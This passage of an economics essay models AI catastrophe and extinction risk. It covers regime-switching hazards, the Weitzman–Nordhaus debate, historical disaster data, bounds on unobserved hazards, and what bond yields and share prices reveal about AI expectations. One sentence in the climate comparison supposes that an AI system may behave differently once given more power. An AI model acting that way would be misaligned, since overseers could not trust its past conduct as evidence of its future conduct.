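Cai and his colleagues chose not to rely on extreme disasters, but the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the extremes might alone determine the answer. His argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) concerns fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

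Weitzman notes that people can learn about ordinary outcomes from experience but rarely see extreme ones. Even if the true distribution is normal, a forecaster who estimates its spread from limited data should use a distribution with fatter tails, because the estimate may be too low. As losses get worse, their probability falls, but the value of a little extra consumption to the people who suffer them rises faster, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

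Weitzman avoids concluding that society should spend an infinite amount by setting a floor under consumption, which he ties to the value of a life. If θ is 2 and a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 years, which he thinks might be closer for a whole civilization, the floor is 0.1 percent. The policy can therefore depend heavily on this value, which nobody knows.

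Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit, and no real society behaves this way. Another condition is that the tail is very fat. In his simplified version, the infinity appears only if θ is at least 1 + k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. Past economic disasters suggest a k of about 3, so θ would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's behaviour normally implies.

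He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If asteroids could destroy the world but nothing could stop the largest ones, their probability would not affect what anyone should do. A hazard reduces to a discount rate under the same condition, when no policy can change it.

Weitzman had answered the 2009 critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009). Nordhaus uses the same family of utility functions in his own climate models. Weitzman argues that if these functions give absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results also depend on an arbitrary choice. As an example, he changes how the model counts damage from heat. In Nordhaus's version, heat removes a share of consumption, so growth can largely compensate for it. If heat instead subtracts directly from well-being, the best policy cuts emissions much more, even with no uncertainty.

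For human extinction, Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. Jones and others count death as zero utility, so extinction is a very large but finite loss. Weitzman's broader objection still holds, because the answer depends on how bad extinction is and on a probability that experience can't settle. But that objection applies equally to a one-off probability and a regime switch, so it isn't a reason to prefer either. The better argument for a switch from climate economics is that a 5 percent loss with an uncertain date was enough to double the cost of carbon.

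### How AI differs from the climate

Climate modellers could tie the hazard to temperature, which scientists measure and can project from emissions. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous AI is. A modeller could use computing power or test scores, but two systems with the same score might differ greatly in safety. Governments can tax carbon by the ton because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, but there is no agreed unit of AI danger to tax.

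Learning about the risk would also be harder. In *Watch Your Step*, a temperature that the planet has already reached without tipping is safe. A year of good behavior from an AI system is weaker evidence of safety, because the system may behave differently when people give it more power, and a more capable successor may fail in ways that the current system could not.

Climate tipping and AI catastrophe differ most in the damage they do. In these models, climate tipping takes decades and leaves nearly everyone alive, so people have time to adapt and can benefit from precautions. The same is true of a recoverable AI catastrophe, such as a long failure of power supplies, but not of extinction, after which savings are useless and insurance has nobody to pay. Prevention is valuable in both cases, but the fall in the discount rate from 3.7 to 2.4 percent doesn't indicate how a risk of extinction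 would change the rate.

The climate precedent therefore supports the method but provides no numbers for AI. It shows that the risk of a random, irreversible switch can change a policy long before the switch is likely to happen.

### Three objections

Critics of explicit switches can fairly say that the probabilities are invented and the results look more exact than they are. Weitzman thought that estimates of the value of avoiding the worst climate catastrophe might at best be right to within a factor of ten, "anything more being false precision". A switch also needs more invented numbers than a one-off probability. If the hazard depends on speed and safety spending, the modeller has to specify its starting level and how it responds to each.

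But leaving out the switch amounts to setting the hazard at zero, which is also a precise number. Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* concedes that such estimates are "somewhat faux-precise" but prefers them to none. Modellers can also test a range of values. Cai and colleagues varied the hazard, the damage and the speed of tipping, and under their main assumptions about preferences, the carbon cost in the cases they list ran from $112 to $462. All of these values are above the $94 they got without tipping, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

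In Jones's example, raising the hazard from 1 to 2 percent a year was enough to rule out using the AI at all. AI modellers may find that plausible values fall on both sides of a threshold like that. If so, they should report the threshold rather than a recommendation. If one number is enough to find the threshold, as in Sytsma's break-even calculation, a regime switch adds little.

A finance ministry doesn't need to plan for extinction in much of its work, since there would be no taxes to collect and no pensions to pay. Suppose pensions in 2045 will cost $100 billion if people survive, and there is an 18 percent chance that they won't. The expected bill is $82 billion, but the ministry should plan for the full $100 billion, because if it set aside only the expected amount, it would be $18 billion short if people survived.

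The objection fails for spending before the switch. A ministry has to decide how much to spend on safety research and whether to subsidize faster AI development, and both decisions could change the chance of extinction. It also needs plans for catastrophes that leave survivors, who would need food, electricity and a working payments system.

Richey has a more basic complaint about the extreme lines on the Dallas Fed chart. He calls them "stories with axes" and worries that a central bank lends them its credibility by printing them beside real data. He prefers to trust the long-run growth trend. He is right that a line with no probability attached can look as well supported as the trend next to it. Wynne and Derr give caveats about both lines in the text, but someone who sees only the chart will miss them.

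Richey's argument doesn't rule out a model of catastrophe. He complains that the lines "aren't risk models or tail-event simulations", and a regime-switching model is both. It would state its hazard rate, so critics could change the rate and see the effect. The steady trend is also weak evidence about a danger that would begin only with a new technology. A modeller could respond to Richey's criticism by plotting growth for the futures in which people survive and putting the survival probability on a separate chart, labelled as an assumption.

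### Which questions need a switch?

Nordhaus suggests a practical test of whether unlikely disasters matter to a decision. He imagines officials writing a building code for an earthquake zone. They begin with earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, then allow for rarer and stronger ones. If the required distance between buildings and the fault soon stops changing, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes.

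An AI modeller can do something similar by setting the hazard to zero, then to a range of plausible values, and checking whether the best choice changes. The table gives the simplest method that should be adequate for each of several purposes.

| Purpose | Simplest adequate method |
|---|---|
| Projecting jobs and wages to 2030 | Separate growth scenarios |
| Budgeting for pensions in 2045 | Growth scenarios in which people survive |
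| Deciding whether to take a single, immediate gamble | One-off probability |
| Preparing for a disaster that leaves survivors | Switch with a recovery regime |
| Setting the total size of a safety budget | One-off probability or a hazard for each policy |
| Deciding when to spend a safety budget | Switch with a hazard that responds to spending |
| Choosing the pace of AI development | Switch with a hazard that responds to speed |

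A labour-market projection to 2030 doesn't much need a regime switch, because its results, like unemployment insurance, matter only if people survive. Even AI's eventual power may matter little over such a short period, and the economics blog Money and Banking argues that it is probably not the main influence on the economy over the next few years. The projection would need a switch only if the danger of catastrophe were already changing how firms invest or households save.

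A planner setting a long-run safety budget should keep spending until the well-being people give up equals the fall in the hazard multiplied by the value of the future it protects. A one-off calculation like Jones's can give a rough total, but it can't show whether to spend the money now or in twenty years. The timing matters a great deal if safety research takes time, as it does in Gan's models. To work it out, the modeller has to know how large the hazard is at each date and how long research takes to reduce it.

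The simple methods do worst when comparing fast and slow development. Moving quickly through a dangerous stage of AI can raise or lower the chance of survival, depending on how speed affects the hazard. Applying the same probability of disaster to a fast plan and a slow one would favour the fast one in either case, because its benefits come sooner. A higher discount rate would strengthen that preference.

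## What can history say about the odds?

Economists usually estimate the odds of a regime switch by dividing the number of times economies have left a regime by the number of years they have spent in it. This works for wars and depressions, which have happened often enough to count, but it can't work for the end of an AI boom, which has never happened.

### The record of economic disasters

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) extended the count of disasters from which Barro had earlier estimated a 1.7 percent yearly chance of disaster. Their annual data run to 2006 and start in 1870 where records allow. They defined a disaster as a peak-to-trough fall of at least 10 percent in consumption or GDP per head. Barro had used a threshold of 15 percent, which is the main reason his estimate was lower than theirs.

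| | Consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 24 | 36 |
| Disasters | 95 | 152 |
| Average fall | 22% | 21% |
| Average time from peak to trough | 3.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Chance that a disaster starts, per normal year | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Chance that a disaster ends, per disaster year | 28% | 29% |

The last two rows show the yearly probabilities of switching between normal times and disaster in a two-regime model. The consumption data contain 2,620 normal years and 343 disaster years. Dividing the 95 disasters by the number of normal years gives a 3.6 percent chance of entering a disaster. All 95 eventually ended, so dividing them by the number of disaster years gives a 28 percent chance of leaving one.

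Most of these disasters were too mild to count as catastrophes here, since a 10 percent fall is closer to a deep recession. Only 11 of the 95 falls in consumption reached 40 percent, so the chance of one that large was about 0.4 percent a year for each country. Nine of the 11 happened during the world wars. The other two came during the Spanish Civil War and around the military takeover in Chile in the 1970s. The worst was in Taiwan, the country with the fastest long-run growth in the data, where consumption per head had fallen by 68 percent by 1945.

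Few countries recover that well. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) estimates that countries later regain roughly half of the consumption they lose. After a 40 percent fall, a typical country would end up about 20 percent below its old path. Barro's original model treated the whole loss as permanent.

This is good evidence that economies can collapse for ordinary reasons and grow again. A modeller could use it to set the background risk of war or depression in any regime, including a boom. It would also be a reasonable starting point for modelling an AI catastrophe that worked like a war, destroying factories and disrupting trade but leaving most people alive.

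The record of individual countries is weaker evidence about the whole world. It covers thousands of country-years, but these are not independent, because economies tend to collapse at the same time. In a wider list of 35 countries, the two world wars and the Great Depression account for 61 of 134 falls in consumption. The figures are also per head, so they measure the survivors' consumption and leave out how many people died.

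A modeller also can't safely extrapolate from the record to much larger disasters. Barro and Ursúa found that the sizes of past disasters fit a power law well, meaning a curve on which each doubling in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Suppose one modeller fits such a curve to the percentage fall in consumption, and another fits one to the ratio of consumption before the disaster to consumption after it. Both curves can match the 95 falls of at least 10 percent and the 11 of at least 40 percent. They also do about equally well in between. There were 59 falls of at least 15 percent, and the percentage curve predicts 51 while the ratio curve predicts 70. But the percentage curve implies that about one disaster in 30 is a fall of at least 90 percent, while the ratio curve implies about one in 120,000.

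### A regime nobody has seen

Counting gives a misleading answer when a regime has no recorded exits. The estimated hazard is zero, even if the record covers only a few years. Statisticians can instead calculate an upper bound. They find the yearly chance of catastrophe, m, that would leave only a 5 percent chance of getting through n years without one:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher value of m would make the quiet years a surprise. This is the 95 percent upper bound.

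| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since. This record rules out only very high hazards, since even a hazard of 50 percent a year would be consistent with it. Ruling out a hazard above 2 percent, the figure in the three-regime model, would take about 150 years without a catastrophe. All these bounds assume a constant hazard, but the hazard may rise as AI becomes more capable.

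Those four years weren't an AI-driven boom either, since the world economy grew far less than 15 percent a year. So n is zero for the boom regime. Because (1 − m)^0 equals 1 for any m, the data place no bound on m.

Hamilton's method of inferring regimes from growth figures can't estimate the chance of leaving the boom. It estimates the chance of leaving a regime from periods when the economy was probably in that regime, and there are no such periods for the boom. A computer program might still print a number, but that number would come from the program's starting values.

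A modeller can combine the record with a prior belief about the hazard, but with only four years of data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Two people can use the same evidence correctly and reach very different estimates. Someone who began by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would now expect a chance of about 17 percent. Someone who began by expecting 2 percent, as firmly as if that belief rested on fifty years of data, would now expect 1.9 percent.

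Much longer records exist for older dangers. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the same formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 a year for steady natural risks such as asteroids. Advanced AI has existed for almost none of that time, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### Feared events missing from the record

The historical record may be too short to include a disaster that was possible all along. Economists call this the peso problem. In the early 1970s, Mexico kept its currency at a fixed rate against the dollar, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. Investors still held dollars because they feared a devaluation, which came in 1976. Anyone studying only the years before it might have concluded that these investors were giving up interest for no reason.

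Suppose investors think there is a 5 percent chance each year that a currency will lose half its value. They expect to lose 2.5 percent a year on average, so they want about that much extra interest. There is a 36 percent chance that twenty years will pass without a devaluation. In that case, the investors will seem to have been paid extra for taking no risk, even though they judged the risk correctly.

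Similarly, Rietz explains the high returns on shares by investors' fear of a crash that may not appear in the data. Prices and behaviour can reflect such a danger, but only through people's fears, which can be wrong.

Barro and Ursúa dealt with the peso problem by adding countries. American consumption fell by 10 percent or more only twice in their data, by 16 percent in the decline ending in 1921 and by 21 percent in the one ending in 1933. The United States did well economically in both world wars, while much of the world suffered its worst losses. They argue that other countries' experience is therefore a better guide to American risks than America's own history, in which luck played a large part. We can't do the same for human extinction, because we have no other civilizations like ours to add to the sample.

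Disasters can also destroy the records needed to measure them. Malaysia and Singapore have figures going back to 1900 but none for most of the Second World War. Counting only the surviving years would make both countries look safer than they were, so Barro and Ursúa left them out of their main estimates. They also found that an earlier set of figures for Mexico followed a smooth line through the revolution and civil war, which hid the crisis.

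Extinction is the extreme case because it leaves nobody to keep records. Anyone who looks back over their species' history will find that it has survived, whether it was safe or lucky. This is an observer selection effect, and people disagree about how much it should change estimates of risk.

A danger that has existed for 100 years might have had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, or a 2 percent chance. Humanity would have had a 90 percent chance of surviving the century at the lower rate and a 13 percent chance at the higher one. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely, and who treats survival as ordinary evidence, should now be 87 percent confident in the lower rate. But one can object that observers would find a record of survival under either rate, so it can't favour one over the other. The odds would then stay at 50–50, and humanity's 300,000-year record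 of survival would set no bound on natural risks.

The objection goes too far, at least for recent dangers. Philosophers often compare the situation to a prisoner surviving a firing squad. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Most people alive today were also alive four years ago and could have died since, so their survival is ordinary evidence about AI. The question is harder for the distant past, because different events then would usually have meant that other people, or nobody, existed now. For AI, the answer matters little, because ignoring the evidence of survival altogether would only raise the upper bound from 53 to 100 percent.

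### Singularities in long growth series

Some researchers have looked for signs of a coming switch in the shape of past growth. Over thousands of years, population and output have grown faster than exponentially, so their doubling times have shortened. If the first doubling took 100 years and each one after it took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years. Mathematicians call the date at which the curve becomes infinite a finite-time singularity.

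In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about 2,000 years of population figures. It reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they chose the date as a joke, but their curve fit the history well. It failed soon afterwards, as world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

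Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, the authors of *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population, world GDP and share prices. The general form was

p(t) = A + B × (t_c − t)^z

where p is the quantity they were studying, t_c is the date of the singularity and A, B and z set the shape of the curve. For population, the best fit put the singularity in 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, which moved the date to 2056, although another solution gave 2079. After refitting the curve to several versions of the data, with a few points added or removed, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

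The ten years measure how much the date moved between those versions, not the chance that anything will happen by 2062. Johansen and Sornette also had to choose among many possible curves for the Dow Jones share index. They discarded most because the parameters fell outside the ranges that their earlier work on stock-market crashes had suggested. The curve they preferred reached its singularity in 2053, but the agreement between the dates is less impressive after so much selection.

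Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity as a sign of "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime", not as a forecast that population or output would become infinite. They took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as evidence that the change had begun. This makes the theory hard to test, since both faster and slower growth can support it. Their suggestions for the new regime include a severe recession and a peaceful society that values knowledge more than material wealth, and they give no probability for either.

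Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a model that does produce probabilities. In the technical version, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted it to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. These rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. In simplified form, the model is

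growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is gross world product, s measures how much reinvestment adds to growth, and δ is a constant that allows for depreciation. If B were zero, growth would be steady apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that doubling the size of the economy makes the reinvestment term about 46 percent larger.

The shocks matter because a plague or an early invention can shift everything that follows. Each simulation is an alternative history, and some take off thousands of years before others. In simulations that start from the real economy of 2019, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047. The chance that a path never does is about 1 in 10^69.

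This strange result has a sensible economic basis. Suppose output equals the level of technology multiplied by the quantity of all other inputs, and both start at 1. If people invest enough to raise each to 2, output rises to 4. With four times as much output to invest, they can add 4 to each, raising each to 6 and output to 36. In many standard growth models, growth stays steady only because the modeller assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Roodman concludes that the long-run system may be less stable than those models suggest.

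Roodman's own model underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century, when the industrial revolution took hold, and overpredicts it since 1990. When he extended the data back to 1 million BCE, the model gave early humans a 97.8 percent chance of never taking off. He suggests that observer selection could explain this result, since only people on a path that took off could study the question. The other explanation is that the model is incomplete, as he says it surely is. That seems the safer conclusion, because the model uses the same rules before and after the invention of language and doesn't allow income and population to affect each other separately.

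These probabilities describe infinite output, which is impossible. Growth must eventually reach a limit that the model leaves out, and the historical data don't show whether people would survive reaching it. The 1 in 10^69 is therefore not a sensible estimate of human safety, although taken literally it would mean that the world economy is almost certain not to fade away. In the three-regime model, evidence of accelerating growth might raise the chance of entering the boom, but the chance of catastrophe during the boom would remain unknown.

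Roodman shows how a boom could end in collapse, using a separate simulation with no random shocks. He adds natural resources that production uses up and that renew slowly. Output takes off, resources run down, and the economy collapses. But he chose those rules by hand to illustrate a possibility, and the people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run out. To turn the simulation into a forecast, he would have to estimate how likely people are to conserve resources or find substitutes in time.

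## Can market prices reveal the odds?

Market prices might show how likely investors think an AI boom is to end in catastrophe, although history can't show the actual odds. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so a growing fear of extinction should raise interest rates. But people who expect to be rich soon also have little reason to save, so a rise in rates could reflect either belief.

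### Growth and extinction in one interest rate

A real interest rate is an interest rate after inflation. Suppose someone can lend a dollar today and receive e^r dollars in a year, where r is the real rate. Giving up the dollar costs u′(c₀), the value of a little extra consumption now. The lender discounts next year's well-being at the rate ρ and lives to spend the money with probability e^(−m), where m is the hazard of extinction. Each dollar is then worth u′(c₁), which is less than u′(c₀) if the lender has become richer. People stop wanting to lend more or less when the cost equals the expected benefit:

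u′(c₀) = e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−m) × u′(c₁)

If consumption grows at the rate g, then u′(c₁) is e^(−θg) times u′(c₀), where θ is relative risk aversion. Cancelling u′(c₀) and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + θg + m

Suppose ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and the real interest rate is 5 percent. Investors might expect 4 percent growth and no danger, or 2 percent growth and a 2 percent chance of extinction each year. If θ is 2, then 2 percent growth with no danger would also produce a 5 percent rate. Inferring the hazard from the interest rate therefore requires knowing ρ, θ and expected growth.

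### What low rates rule out

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 essay that if a boom and extinction would both raise real interest rates, then low rates are evidence against both. The US government's 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and the UK had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4 percent in autumn 2021.

To estimate how high real rates should have been, they used researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast, in which the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives rises from 2 percent to 4 percent over 30 years. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise growth jumps to 30 percent a year. With log utility (θ = 1), the model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI never comes. A 50 percent chance of arrival by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. Real rates in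 their data had never exceeded 5 percent.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not especially likely within 30 to 50, or the market was badly wrong. If their model is roughly right, their case is strong against very short timelines but weaker against moderate ones. Even without AI, the model's interest rate is 1.2 percentage points above the actual one. A 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only 1.1 points, which the model's error could easily mask.

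The model is even less informative about survival. The interest rate rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent when the chance that the AI kills everyone goes from 0 to 100 percent. Under Cotra's forecast, there is about a 37 percent chance that transformative AI won't have arrived after 30 years. If its arrival always means extinction, a 30-year bond has value only in those futures. If it always means a boom, the bond also has value in the other futures, but in most of them very little. Ten years of 30 percent annual growth make people 14 times richer, and with log utility an extra dollar is then worth a fourteenth as much to them.

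The link between real interest rates and growth is better supported by evidence than the link between rates and extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared real rates with professional growth forecasts in a large group of countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, ten-year real rates typically rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in rates.

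The evidence on mortality comes from how people respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Human extinction is different, though, because people who expect only their own early death can still save for their children.

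Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating economic growth as one thing. Chow and colleagues allow for a version of this problem, in which AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, so an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. A boom then wouldn't raise rates, but fear of extinction still would. High rates would be a much clearer sign that people feared extinction, though low rates would no longer be evidence against a boom. The question was still open on March 31, 2026, when Halperin recorded an interview that covered, among other topics, why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

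### Disasters that people survive

A recoverable catastrophe can push interest rates down because people save to prepare for it, as the household in the earlier example did. If many households try to save at once, lenders have to accept a lower return.

Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance p of cutting consumption by a fraction b, and that bonds still pay in full afterwards. In a model like Barro's, the real rate with no risk of extinction is then

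r = ρ + θg − p × [(1 − b)^(−θ) − 1]

where g is growth in years without a disaster. The expression in brackets measures how much more a dollar is worth to someone who has just become poorer. If consumption halves and θ is 1, a dollar becomes worth twice as much, so the expression equals 1. The table shows the real rate when ρ is 1 percent and growth is 2 percent.

| Yearly danger | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
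|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% |
| 2% chance of extinction | 5% | 7% |
| 2% chance that consumption halves | 1% | −1% |
| Both dangers | 3% | 1% |

With log utility, the two dangers' effects on the interest rate cancel, so the rate is the same as in a perfectly safe economy. The low rates of 2022 are therefore poor evidence that investors weren't worried about a survivable AI catastrophe.

Barro thinks the same mechanism may explain why expected real rates in the United States were low during major wars. The mechanism works only if people trust government bonds. From 1929 to 1932, US government bills returned 9.3 percent a year after inflation, while shares lost 16.5 percent a year. But in Germany during the First World War, bills lost 15.6 percent a year. An AI disaster that wrecked the payments system or the government's finances might resemble the German case, and investors who expected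 such a disaster would have less reason to buy government bonds.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in rates may be easier to interpret than their levels, because ρ and θ probably don't change much in a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines what happens to US government bonds when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

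They found that bond yields, the annual returns buyers earn by holding bonds until they are repaid, fell around the releases. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, the closest thing to a real interest rate, also fell. Much of the movement came before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models.

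Andrews and Farboodi also checked how each release affected forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and for 13 it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that suggested faster progress. The simple equation predicts the opposite, whether faster progress means more growth or more danger.

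The pattern is probably more than chance, but it rests on only 30 dates, more than half of them in 2025. The researchers compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random ones. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was still statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for 30 days. One release date came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

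In a simplified model, the average release reduced long-run real rates by about 0.098 percentage points. If θ is 2, then expected annual growth must have fallen by 0.049 percentage points, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points, or both must have fallen by smaller amounts. Changes in uncertainty about growth seemed to matter little.

Multiplying these by the 30 releases gives 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves find surprisingly large. The risk figure is hard to believe, because a yearly chance can fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high, and the whole 30-year real rate was just 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. For both to be true, investors would have had to expect falling consumption or be saving heavily against some other danger.

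Faster AI progress could also lower yields without making anyone less hopeful about growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to lose out. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches people who save much of what they gain, which increases the supply of savings. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that faster growth would make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this idea, since the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

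None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise when AI progress disappointed. Those releases may not really have been bad news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast for general AI, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The interpretation has changed more than the finding. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of the same research, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and found a fall of more than 0.12 points. They took it as a sign of lower growth expectations, less fear of extinction, or both, and wrote that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on growth. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) posted a later abstract and answered its own title question with "No". The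 2026 version says that investors may take transformative AI seriously, but leaves open whether they expect more growth or less. That reading is safer, because the bond market seems to react to AI, but its reaction doesn't reveal which outcome investors expect.

### Why doom and bliss look the same

The 2025 version called the two extreme outcomes "doom" and "bliss". In doom, everyone is dead. In bliss, AI has ended scarcity, so people already have everything money could buy. A bond that pays $100 is worthless in both cases, because either nobody is left to spend the money or nobody needs it. Investors will therefore pay the same price for the bond whether they expect a 10 percent chance of doom or a 10 percent chance of bliss. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that asset prices in their model cannot distinguish the two.

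Comparing bond prices can separate both extremes from less dramatic changes. Suppose an ordinary bond costs $60 and an inflation-protected bond that pays on the same date costs $80. If investors see an extra 10 percent chance that neither payment will matter, the prices fall to $54 and $72, but their ratio stays at 0.75. If the ratio changes, investors must have revised their beliefs about futures in which money still has value.

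Around the AI releases, ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, especially for payments nine or more years away. So changing fears of doom or hopes of bliss can't fully explain the fall in yields. Investors may also have started to expect lower long-run inflation.

A very large boom can look like doom in bond prices even if it falls short of bliss. After 20 years of 15 percent growth, people are about 16 times richer. If θ is 2, an extra dollar is then worth less than half a percent of its value today. Bond investors would give that future almost no weight, just as they would give none to extinction.

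### AI shares as insurance

Chow and colleagues list several reasons why AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret, even though these companies should profit from a boom and be worthless after extinction. The winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange, or a government might take its profits. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Capital spending, which Wachter and Wachter study, is no clearer a guide to the danger.

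High prices for AI shares could even be a sign of fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes an economy in which a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving the investor with 25 percent less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple at the same moment, so the investor will pay extra for their shares in advance as insurance against the loss. The protection is incomplete because the founders and early backers of AI companies own much of the most valuable stock.

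Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude to generate the paper, except for a preface, most of one appendix and some corrections by hand. In the preface, Chen warns of errors. One result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, and the model should treat consumption after extinction as undefined rather than zero. Neither mistake undermines the argument about share prices, because a share pays nothing after extinction, however consumption is treated.

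Extinction reduces the value of the insurance. The table gives share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of an AI leap | Chance that the leap kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |

The last two rows are almost identical because each has a 0.8 percent yearly chance of a leap that people survive. The second row also has a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, which lowers both prices slightly. Real share prices move by more than that in an ordinary week, so an investor could not detect the difference.

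Chen compares the model with the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares, which has risen about 50 percent more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. This gap fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that technology companies' profits grew faster. Better evidence would be a rise in AI share prices when investors became more afraid of losing their income to AI, while the companies' expected profits stayed the same.

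### Assets that could separate the outcomes

Extinction would wipe out every payment, so the most informative measure is the price of one asset relative to another that pays on the same date. Chow and colleagues would like to see large markets in GDP-linked bonds, which pay more when the economy grows. Such a bond should gain value relative to an ordinary one if investors come to expect a boom, but both would lose value in the same proportion if investors come to expect extinction.

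The prices of put options could help reveal the odds of a recoverable disaster. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market falls below that price. Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, estimate the probability of disaster from the prices of options that pay only after a very large fall. Those options would also pay after an AI bust in which nobody was hurt, so estimates based on their prices would overstate the odds of a catastrophe unless investors could rule out a bust.

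| Asset | If a boom becomes more likely | If a recoverable disaster becomes more likely | If extinction becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rate | Usually rises | Usually falls | Rises |
| Price of AI shares | Unclear | Unclear | Falls |
| GDP-linked bond, relative to an ordinary bond | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Put option on shares, relative to an ordinary bond | Probably falls | Rises | No change |

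If all of these had good markets, an economist could estimate the growth and disaster terms and subtract them from the real interest rate, leaving ρ plus the hazard of extinction. The answer would depend heavily on θ. Suppose the real rate is 5 percent, ρ is 1 percent, GDP-linked bonds imply growth of 2 percent, and nobody fears a recoverable disaster. The implied hazard of extinction is then 2 percent a year if θ is 1, 1 percent if θ is 1.5, and zero if θ is 2. Even a correct calculation would reveal only the hazard investors feared, as in the peso problem.

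A contract that paid out on extinction would avoid the subtraction, but nobody could collect on it. A promise of $1 million if humanity dies out is worth nothing to the buyer, whether the chance is 1 percent or 99 percent, so its price can't reveal the probability.

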